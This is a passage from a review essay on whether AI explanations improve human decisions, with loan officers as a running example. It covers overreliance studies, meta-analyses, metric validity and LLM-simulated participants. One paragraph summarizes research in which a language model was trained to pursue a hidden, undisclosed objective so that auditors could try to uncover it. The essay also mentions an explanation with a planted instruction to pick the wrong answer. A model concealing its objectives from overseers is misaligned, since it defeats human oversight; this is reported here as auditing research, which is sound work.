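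According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. It puts the assumptions group's odds of a correct review at less than half those of the group with no question (p = 0.002). This is probably because the analysis predicted mistakes instead of correct reviews. That would also explain why it shows people doing better on tasks with planted errors, when the raw figures show them doing worse, and why it shows open-minded thinkers doing worse than others. If the outcome was reversed, the assumptions question did beat having no question. Until the researchers settle this, the experiment is good evidence only that one question worked better than another.

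Separate interviews with 12 people give some idea of how the questions worked. Both often sent people back to the source document, including people who had paid it little attention before. Unlike clicking a button marked "Proceed", returning to the source could plausibly reveal an error.

### Explanations in conversation

Conversation lets users ask for exactly what they need and makes them think in order to ask, so it might combine the benefits of both approaches. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people answered questions about a model faster in conversation than with a static display, but experiments on decisions have been much less encouraging.

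In a study by He and colleagues, 306 people judged ten loan applications with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Everyone decided first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. One group got no explanation, and another had a dashboard with the five methods. Two groups used a conversation with preset options, and in one of these groups the conversation steered people towards the features behind their own first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

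| | Average minutes | Correct decisions | Final agreement with the AI | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Preset conversation | 52 | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Conversation about the user's own reasons | 45 | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| Free conversation with GPT-4 | 62 | 63% | 89% | 11% |

The group that could type questions spent 40 minutes longer than the group with no explanation but was not significantly more accurate. When those participants' first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they nearly always gave up their answer. According to He and colleagues, fluent explanations may have given people an illusion of understanding. The assistant made an average of 13 language model calls per application, so participants may have spent some of the extra time waiting.

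This experiment also complicates the case for forcing functions. All participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, yet most of those who received explanations still abandoned correct answers. Deciding first isn't enough if a persuasive explanation follows. He and colleagues hoped that reminding people of their own reasons would make them more critical, but people who were reminded still kept only 26% of their correct answers.

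Kruschel and colleagues compared a conversational assistant with a fixed list of questions and answers. In this preliminary trial, 42 people estimated bicycle rentals with a transparent model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. They practised with feedback and one of the two kinds of help, then made new estimates without either.

The average error was 101 rentals after conversation and 98 after the fixed list, compared with 121 for the model alone. Scores for understanding the model (50% and 47%) and for identifying where it went wrong (34% and 31%) were also close, and no difference was significant. Participants made only modest use of the help, though sessions averaged 74 minutes. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change the result much, but with 42 people the trial could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The trial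 also had no group without help, so it can't show whether either kind was useful. People may have improved on the model through practice and common sense about the weather.

### Getting the explanation and judging the advice

The findings are consistent if different kinds of effort have different effects. Written maze directions took more work to decode than highlights and protected people less. The free conversation about loans took the most time and left people most willing to drop a right answer. Neither case gives much sign that effort spent obtaining or decoding an explanation makes people more careful, so designers have good reason to remove it. Buçinca and colleagues did find that some effort spent judging the advice can reduce overreliance, but their result is modest, and He and colleagues' participants show how easily an explanation can undo the benefit.

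An officer who changes the card balance to 30% and sees the score rise to 0.71 gets an explanation and tests the model in the same step. Removing that step to save her a few clicks might also remove the test. The refused applicant, by contrast, isn't deciding whether to follow advice. She mainly needs to know what to change and whether the bank has its facts right, so making her work for that information doesn't protect anyone.

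An experiment that separated the two kinds of effort would vary them independently. The bank could give all its officers the same applications, advice and three-feature explanations, and assign them at random to five groups:

| | Decide directly | Judge the advice first | Wait first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation appears at once | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| Officer clicks through menus to get it | Group 4 | Group 5 | – |

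To judge first, officers would mark the entry in the file that most strongly supports or contradicts the recommendation. The wait would last as long as this step usually takes. The software would separately record how long officers took to get the explanation and how long they then took to decide, and officers would fill in a workload questionnaire for each stage. A quarter of the recommendations would be wrong.

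If the effort of getting an explanation is only a cost, group 4 will take longer than group 1 and catch no more mistakes. If judging protects, group 2 will catch more mistakes than group 1, and the bank can check how much good advice group 2 rejects as a result. To detect a fall in overreliance as large as the one Buçinca and colleagues found, from 64% to 48%, the bank would need about 150 decisions on wrong advice in each group, which means at least 15 officers per group if each gets ten wrong recommendations. If group 3 did as well as group 2, the delay alone would probably explain the benefit, and the bank could leave out the marking.

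## Do people decide better with explanations than without them?

The work that goes into getting and checking an explanation pays off only if people decide better with it than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered the broadest evidence on this, from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included an experiment only if it reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. They found 106 such experiments in 74 papers. Many of these tested several conditions, which gave 370 results in all. (Guo and colleagues cite the work as covering 370 studies, roughly half of them with explanations. The 370 are results, and 142 of them, or 38%, involved explanations.)

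Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.3 means a gain of three points. These are the averages, with 95% intervals:

| People with AI, compared with | Explanation given | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
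| People alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

People with AI advice decided much better than people alone, but usually less well than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. The difference in the first row is −0.03, with a margin of about ±0.17 if the two sets of results are independent. For the loan officers, that would be between a loss of two points and a gain of one and a half, so an average gain of three points looks unlikely.

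This is weaker evidence than an experiment comparing decisions with and without explanations, because the two columns come partly from different tasks, people and AI systems. If researchers tended to add explanations where people were already struggling, a real benefit could fail to show up in the averages. The averages also combine good explanations with bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to put less emphasis on explanations. That seems premature, but anyone who claims that explanations generally improve decisions now needs better evidence than this comparison.

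Performance did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people judged fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. For pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Explanations are supposed to give that skill to people who lack it.

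### Learning from the outcome

People may need practice before they can use an explanation, and most of these experiments gave them little. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical participant did about 30 cases in one session with no practice round.

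People who worked with AI and got explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). People who got both explanations and feedback tended to do better than that baseline (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

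This is plausible, since an officer who learns that the model was wrong can look back at its explanation and see what a bad one looks like. But none of the ten papers assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have had easier tasks or better explanations. The written explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* are a counterexample, since they increased reliance without improving accuracy even though all 320 participants learned after each choice whether they had been right.

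That experiment had only 20 scored cases per person. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so a participant would have seen perhaps six mistakes, which may be too few to learn from. A bank could give its officers far more practice by having them work through old loans with known outcomes.

### Fake hotel reviews and honest beer reviews

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older experiments to work out why explanations help in some tasks and not in others. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and the comparison group saw the AI's confidence. The table shows how much each explanation changed accuracy, where 0.10 is ten percentage points:

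| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Influential words highlighted | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Hotel reviews | Two similar reviews shown | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −0.02 to 0.00 |

The random highlighting is a placebo, and it produced about 70% of the gain from the real highlighting. Without it, the experiment would have looked like a clear success for highlighting. At most three of the ten points can be credited to the choice of words, and even that is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Any highlighting may make people read more slowly or be more willing to go along with the AI. If the comparison group for hotel reviews did not see the AI's predictions, part of all three gains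 would come from the predictions.

Guo and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by how much people already knew. Few people can tell a fake hotel review from a real one. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the information an ideal reasoner could have got from the text. The highlighted words and similar reviews, taken alone, each contained 40% to 50% of that information, so people had a lot to gain from them. Most people can tell whether a beer review is favourable, and the explanations contained almost nothing that their decisions didn't already reflect.

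This accounts well for the null result on sentiment but less well for the hotel reviews, because ten randomly chosen words give a reader very little evidence of whether a review is honest. So the spare information existed, but it isn't clear that the explanations worked by conveying it.

Another experiment gives some support for showing similar cases. V. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on two tasks, one using a table of personal data and the other using short texts. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), similar cases were the only explanations that improved overall performance on either task. When people predicted incomes from the table, those who saw highlighted features did worse than the comparison group. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) adds that highlighted features tended to increase overreliance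 on the income task when the AI was wrong. A loan file is also a table of personal data, so the bank has some reason to try showing the past case before it tries LIME.

### Predicting what the model will do

An auditor may care more about knowing how a model will treat the next applicant than about getting each loan right. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior. Their participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave 2,166 usable answers about two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000.

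The study compared five explanation methods. LIME gave weights for five features. Anchor gave a rule that almost guarantees the prediction. The prototype method showed the most similar known example. The decision-boundary method showed step by step how to edit the input until the prediction changed. The fifth method combined the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal made sure the model was wrong on half the cases, so that students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer.

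| Method | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The figures are changes in percentage points, and the same answers are grouped once by type of data and once by type of test. Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032), and chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty comparisons. The intervals are wide, typically nine or ten points on either side, so several of the other methods might have a useful effect that this experiment was too small to detect.

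Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but the students were also seeing the same cases for a second time. No group saw them again without explanations, so practice could account for part of each gain. It probably doesn't account for all of LIME's 11-point gain, because students who used the combined method on the same data had the same practice and hardly improved.

The model had classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor gave that one word as its rule. When the review was changed to use "teary" instead, the rule no longer applied, so it gave students no idea what the model would do. The model switched to negative. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right. An auditor would need to know what the model does when a rule's condition fails, and a rule that only gives a sufficient condition for a prediction doesn't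 include that information.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct answers. The combined explanations were among the best rated, but on the census data they improved students' accuracy by a third of a percentage point.

### Do explanations change a first choice?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, the 283 people in the analysis made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then predicted again. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation. The other groups saw either the most important data highlighted in the student's record, a bar chart of the same kind of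 information, or a text describing it.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. Text explanations raised the odds of switching by a factor of 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9, while highlighting had no significant effect. Multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise a switch rate of 35% to about 78%, a little more than double, so Spillner and colleagues are wrong to describe people as 6.5 times "as likely" to switch. The 6.5 estimate is also very imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 22, and applies only to people with no experience of AI. For people with experience, the factor for text was about 1.8.

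Switching more would be good if people switched mainly when the AI was right. These are the switch rates for the people who read text explanations:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of AI | 77% | 73% |
| Experience of AI | 51% | 37% |

The newcomers followed the text almost regardless of whether it led them to the right answer. Experienced people were more selective, but they rejected about half the corrections they needed. The groups who saw text and bar charts took part in a later round with a different AI, so some of the difference between formats may come from the AI. All this analysis was exploratory, because the researchers had designed the experiment to answer other questions.

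The researchers changed their approach after finding that people barely read the explanations. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on their second decision. The later round also included a hidden check: the explanation for one student contained an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice in that case, and people generally spent only about half as long on suggestions that matched their own choice. An officer who has already decided to refuse an applicant may therefore never read the explanation that would show her why the model's refusal is mistaken.

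People's accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards. These figures include the group with no explanation, so the increase measures the value of the AI's suggestions. People would have scored about 73% by copying every suggestion.

### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

How much an explanation helps depends partly on what else a person can consult. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and stated its certainty as a percentage, and participants could click to open the two documents it had used. The AI was wrong about half the claims. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, for instance that the two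 documents conflicted, and a third got no explanation.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Helpfulness of the explanation, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

People in all three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well, and the differences in how often they used the AI were not significant. Explanations made people much less likely to open both documents every time, yet those who had one did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Checking less could save effort, but it could also leave people without the protection of the documents if an explanation were more misleading.

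Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so the experiment measured reliance rather than whether people reached the truth. Someone who always asked for more research would avoid every wrong verdict but never finish a job. Warren and colleagues first planned to ask whether each claim was true, but changed the question after a trial run in which people read the documents, made up their own minds and ignored the AI. This fits what Guo and colleagues found for beer reviews, which people could also judge without help.

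One participant described how an explanation can help: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." People in this study could compare the explanation with the documents, whereas Spillner and colleagues' participants had a table of facts about a student and no independent way to tell how those facts related to graduation.

### More agreement or better decisions

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can raise people's accuracy while making them worse at catching mistakes. In the experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, which their training material defined as praising specific effort, not just saying "good job". Each person made 20 judgements under each of five conditions: no AI, the AI's label alone, the label with a written reason, the label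 with the relevant words highlighted, and the label with both. The AI, a version of GPT-4, was right in 80% of cases.

Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy. Explanations raised the average time per judgement from 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 13. Written reasons significantly increased overreliance (p = 0.004). The table compares the label alone with the label plus both kinds of explanation. The last row can be calculated from the other two rows and the AI's accuracy.

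| | Tutors, label only | Tutors, explained | Public, label only | Public, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all cases | 70.3% | 72.9% | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 34.0% | 28.2% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| Right, when the AI was right | 79.4% | 84.1% | 86.6% | 92.0% |

Both groups were 2.6 points more accurate with the explanations. The difference wasn't significant, but suppose it were real. It would have come entirely from people agreeing with the AI more often. The arithmetic is

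change in accuracy = p·a − (1 − p)·b

where p is the AI's accuracy, a is how much more often people are right when the AI is right, and b is how much less often they are right when it is wrong. For the tutors, a is 4.7 points and b is 5.8, so the change is 0.8 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 5.8 = 2.6. The harm per case is larger than the benefit per case, but the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong.

If an explanation made people agree with the AI more often by the same amount x whether or not it was right, their accuracy would change by (2p − 1)x, where p is the AI's accuracy. This is an improvement whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With the bank's 97% accurate model, the gain would be 0.94x. But a bank that only wanted the officer to agree with the model could use the model alone and avoid paying the officer. In the experiment, GPT-4 alone would have scored 80%, higher than every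 group.

The bank employs officers to catch the model's mistakes, so for this purpose an explanation improves their decisions only if b is negative, meaning that they are right more often when the model is wrong. None of the explanations clearly achieved that. Highlighting alone came closest for the tutors, whose error rate when the AI was wrong was 65.4%, compared with 66.0% when they saw only the label. Part of that error can't be attributed to the AI, since the tutors got about 52% of these cases wrong without it.

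Expertise didn't solve the problem. The tutors followed bad advice less often than the public did, but they also overrode more good advice and were less accurate overall. They were also slightly, though not significantly, less accurate without the AI, so they may not have been experts at this task. Similarly, the bank's experienced officers might catch more of the model's mistakes than novices who follow its recommendations, but still approve more bad loans.

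### Auditing language models

Researchers who inspect language models have begun to ask the same question about their own tools. In the best-known exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that it wouldn't disclose, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals, for example with sparse autoencoders, and search its training data, while the team that failed could only send the model questions.

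This shows that a hidden objective can be found, but it is weak evidence of how much the autoencoders contributed. The successful teams had several advantages, and access to the training data alone might have been enough. With four teams, one may also just have been less skilled or less lucky. To measure the value of the autoencoders, an experimenter would need many more teams, all with the same training data and time, and would give a random half of them the autoencoders as well.

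Guo and colleagues tested explanations on a much simpler audit, comparing results with and without them. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor saw a prompt and one model's reply, and had to say whether that model was toxic. When given an explanation, it also saw short descriptions of the most important features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model's activity.

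The auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy changed as follows:

| Features shown | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

Guo and colleagues calculated that three features already gave an ideal reasoner nearly all the available information, and that a fourth and fifth added nothing. The simulated auditor kept improving with more than three features, so it must have been using the first three poorly. Guo and colleagues suggest that training might help auditors use them better.

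The gain of four points is small but fairly precise (interval 0.03 to 0.05). Its implications for people are less clear, because Qwen3-14B also wrote the feature descriptions and may use its own phrasing more easily than a person would. The comparison with no features is also less reliable because the instructions differed. Only the prompt with features assigned the model the role of a security analyst examining a language model, which could have changed its answers whatever the features said. This can't explain why five features did better than one, since both used the same instructions.

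The result also doesn't show that people would do better with five features than with three, because a language model can read a fourth and fifth description without fatigue or losing track of the first. A stand-in can also differ from a person by needing less help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* repeated V. Chen and colleagues' experiment with AI models, which were so accurate on the text task without help that explanations could improve their accuracy only a little. The paper therefore based its main analysis on the income task. A simulated audit could underestimate a tool's value for the same reason, if the simulated auditor already has the information that a person would need the tool to find.

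The experiment also differs from a real audit because Guo and colleagues' auditor knew that toxicity was the issue and had only two possible answers. Marks and colleagues' teams had to work out what to look for. A description of an unexpected feature might be most useful in that situation, because it could lead auditors to a question nobody had thought to ask. An experiment with a yes-or-no answer can't measure that benefit.

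### Where explanations are likely to help

Explanations helped most clearly when people found the task hard on their own and the explanation gave them something to check. The hard mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study met both conditions. People also found the hotel reviews hard to judge, but the placebo makes it doubtful how much the content of the explanations contributed. The beer reviews weren't hard for people to judge on their own, and most feature attributions don't give people something to check, since they rarely show whether a prediction is right.

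A person also needs a reason to read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues' participants had little reason when the AI agreed with them, so the bank shouldn't count on explanations to reveal mistakes that the officer and the model share. Feedback may be another condition, but the evidence for it will remain suggestive until a study assigns feedback at random.

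## Do computed scores predict how people fare?

A bank can score a dozen explanation methods overnight, but testing even two of them with loan officers takes thousands of decisions. If computed scores predicted how well officers do, most of those experiments would be unnecessary. To test whether scores predict this, researchers score a set of explanations, show the same explanations to people, and check whether people do better with the higher-scoring ones.

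### Seven metrics and 85 counterfactual explanations

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They used three models, which predicted whether a mushroom is edible, which of seven obesity levels a person falls into, and whether a patient has heart disease. One method generated all 85 explanations. Each of the 167 participants saw 12 of them and rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation got about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one quality score.

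They also computed seven metrics for each explanation, including simple ones such as the number of features changed and the total size of the change. Only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score across all 85 explanations (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality scores. The trust score is the altered case's distance from the nearest examples of any other class divided by its distance from the nearest examples of its new class, so distances of 3 and 2 give a score of 1.5. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size.

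Some of those near-zero figures combine opposite patterns. For mushrooms, people seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity levels, they seemed to prefer richer explanations, which changed features that were less closely related and covered more of what influenced the model's output (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating.

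These preferences may run in the opposite direction, because answers ranged from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no" and the paper doesn't mention reversing them. If the researchers didn't reverse them, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms and gave worse ratings to explanations with higher trust scores. The correlations would be just as weak either way.

Combining the weak metrics generally didn't predict ratings well either. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model and tested each on explanations left out of the fitting. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average rating. The best kind of model overall averaged −0.47, which is worse than always guessing the average. In the example they examine most closely, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best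 combination used three metrics and reached 0.33. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse. They conclude that the metrics don't complement each other, but 25 or 30 explanations per data set are too few to show that, because a model fitted to so few cases can easily get worse with an extra input even if the input is useful.

The study has other limits. Participants rated the explanations but made no decisions. Within each data set, the researchers could reliably detect only large correlations, of 0.5 or more. The explanations also got very similar ratings (a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale), so there was little variation for any metric to predict. The ratings may have been similar because the explanations had already passed a computed check. The method found a change that altered the prediction in only 991 of 2,108 test cases, and the study left out the rest. It therefore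 tested whether metrics can rank explanations that all alter the prediction.

### Eight versions of SHAP in fraud review

Scores might predict decisions better than they predict ratings. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. The analysts saw the same layout every time. These are the results for four versions, as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference:

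| Version | Computed scores | Clarity | Confidence | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Best when removing features | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Filtered conditional | Best when restoring features; most concentrated; least stable | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Joint-marginal | Tied for worst when restoring features | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | Least concentrated | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

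Clarity is measured against the average explanation, and the other two outcomes are measured against no explanation. The two versions with the best faithfulness scores were the ones analysts were least likely to call clear. Across individual cases, more concentrated explanations were also associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that people find them easier.

No version reliably changed accuracy, so the study couldn't test whether the scores predict differences in accuracy. It related the scores only to clarity and confidence. Its data therefore don't establish Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' conclusion that the scores are "decoupled" from how useful explanations are for decisions. Differences in accuracy may still exist, since the ratio of 1.04 for the zero baseline is compatible with anything from about 0.7 to 1.5. The clearer finding is that several versions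 made analysts more confident without making them detectably more accurate.

The computed scores also disagree with one another. The filtered conditional version ranked first of the eight when the researchers restored features and sixth when they removed them, though both tests are meant to measure faithfulness. Liedeker and colleagues cite M4, a 2023 benchmark in which faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly and could rank the same methods in contradictory orders. When two scores rank methods in opposite orders, at most one can predict well how people fare.

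### Satisfaction and practice tasks

Ratings are themselves a weak proxy for performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people learned to choose the age at which someone should claim a US Social Security pension. They made ten practice choices and saw the best answer after each. A third got no explanation. Another third got a placebo explanation, for example that filing at 70 pays the most in the long run. The rest got an actionable explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should wait because the monthly payments will be higher. Everyone then took a test without help.

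People who had seen actionable explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for placebic explanations and 2.87 for none. The actionable group's error was significantly smaller than the placebic group's (p = 0.0025) but not significantly smaller than that of the group with no explanations (p = 0.07), although the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses. Yet the two groups that saw explanations were equally satisfied with the software, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

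Answers to other survey questions tracked performance better. People who said the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors (r = −0.39). But they answered after the test, which had shown them their error on every choice, so their answers may only reflect their results.

A simplified task can mislead as well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020) asked 183 people to predict whether a simulated AI would judge a plate of food to be above a given fat content. Some explanations showed four similar plates, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's advice and the same two kinds of explanation.

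| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Judging the food: preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task showed no difference in accuracy, so it did not reveal that similar plates helped people catch mistakes. People preferred similar plates in that task but preferred the other explanation when they made real judgements. Choosing the explanation they preferred in the realistic task would therefore have left more mistakes uncaught. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

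They suggest that predicting an AI's output forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. In an in-person study that fits this account, 11 people judged the food while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Results from forward simulation, including Hase and Bansal's, may therefore be weak evidence of how an explanation works for a busy loan officer.

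### Training a program to take the test

An evaluator can simulate the user instead of relying on scores or ratings. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning program, or agent, on what a participant would see and the right answers, then tested it on new cases. They trained one agent with each explanation and one without, so they could measure how much each explanation helped. They compared agents with people on three tasks: predicting a model's output, saying whether raising one feature would raise the model's score, and detecting a hidden error in the model's training data.

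| Task | Information shown | Agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 89% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 82% | 71% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 95% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 53% | 41% |
| | No explanation | 56% | 49% |
| Detect a data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67% | 41% |

The agents identified the explanations that helped people most. On the second task, LIME gave both agents and people a large advantage, while SHAP gave neither an advantage. The human figures for the first task come from Hase and Bansal and seem to combine their two tests, so that comparison is less exact.

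The agents didn't predict people's accuracy, which was 7 to 33 percentage points lower than theirs. Small differences in the agents' accuracy were also unreliable. With 16 training examples, the agent on the second task did slightly worse with SHAP than with no explanation, but with 1,000 examples it did slightly better. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend acting only on clear differences, and using agents to choose which explanations to test on people.

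*Beyond Proxy Metrics* gives a condition that helps explain why large gaps carry over better. Suppose officers judge 82% of applications correctly with explanation A and 79% with B. If a simulated user scores 90% and 88%, it overestimates by 8 and 9 points. Those errors differ by one point, less than the three-point gap between the officers' results, so A still comes first. If it scores 91% with B, the errors differ by four points and the order reverses. In general, the order is safe if

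|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

where e is the simulation's error for each explanation and h is people's true result. A simulation can be badly wrong about accuracy and still rank explanations correctly, provided it is wrong by about the same amount for each.

### Language models as participants

A language model can simulate a user with just a prompt and no special training. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven language models to repeat an experiment on counterfactual and causal explanations and reproduced most of its conclusions. *ConSim* (2025) used language models as simulated users at a much larger scale, but presented this as an approximation that could justify later studies with people.

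*Beyond Proxy Metrics* tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies and compared how models and people ranked the explanations. The rank correlation averaged 0.65, which is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and two random orderings of three items have a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The analysis also treats the human ranking as certain, although people's scores in one study were close together (63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%). About 100 responses from a model are usually enough to settle its ranking, but collecting more won't correct a ranking that differs from people's.

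In one of the five studies, which resembles the bank's problem, 14 language models rated how willing they would be to follow 200 plans for turning a loan refusal into an approval. All 14 gave lower ratings to plans that required larger changes, as people had in the original study, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. But a language model gives up nothing by agreeing to reduce its debts, so its ratings can't show whether a refused applicant would actually reduce theirs.

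Other comparisons have been less favourable. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o, an older model, did not accurately simulate 30 people. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people and language models agreed on the rank of only one kind of explanation, the baseline. People also disagreed with each other much more than the models did, so simulated officers may agree with each other more than real officers would. Both people and models rated longer explanations higher (correlations of 0.46 and 0.51), so part of any agreement between them may be due to length.

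### Language models as judges

Evaluators also ask language models to grade explanations directly. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique*. The five at large technology companies said automated judges were almost always their default for evaluating open-ended text. One interviewee said that "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it". If people trust a score only when it matches their own judgment, they must still judge the explanation themselves, and the score adds little.

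In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations on eight qualities and found a correlation of 0.69 with ratings from 48 people. But its faithfulness ratings correlated strongly with stability (up to 0.75) and almost not at all with a feature-removal test (−0.13). The prompt named the explanation method, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4 couldn't run the underlying models, so it may have been rating the methods by reputation.

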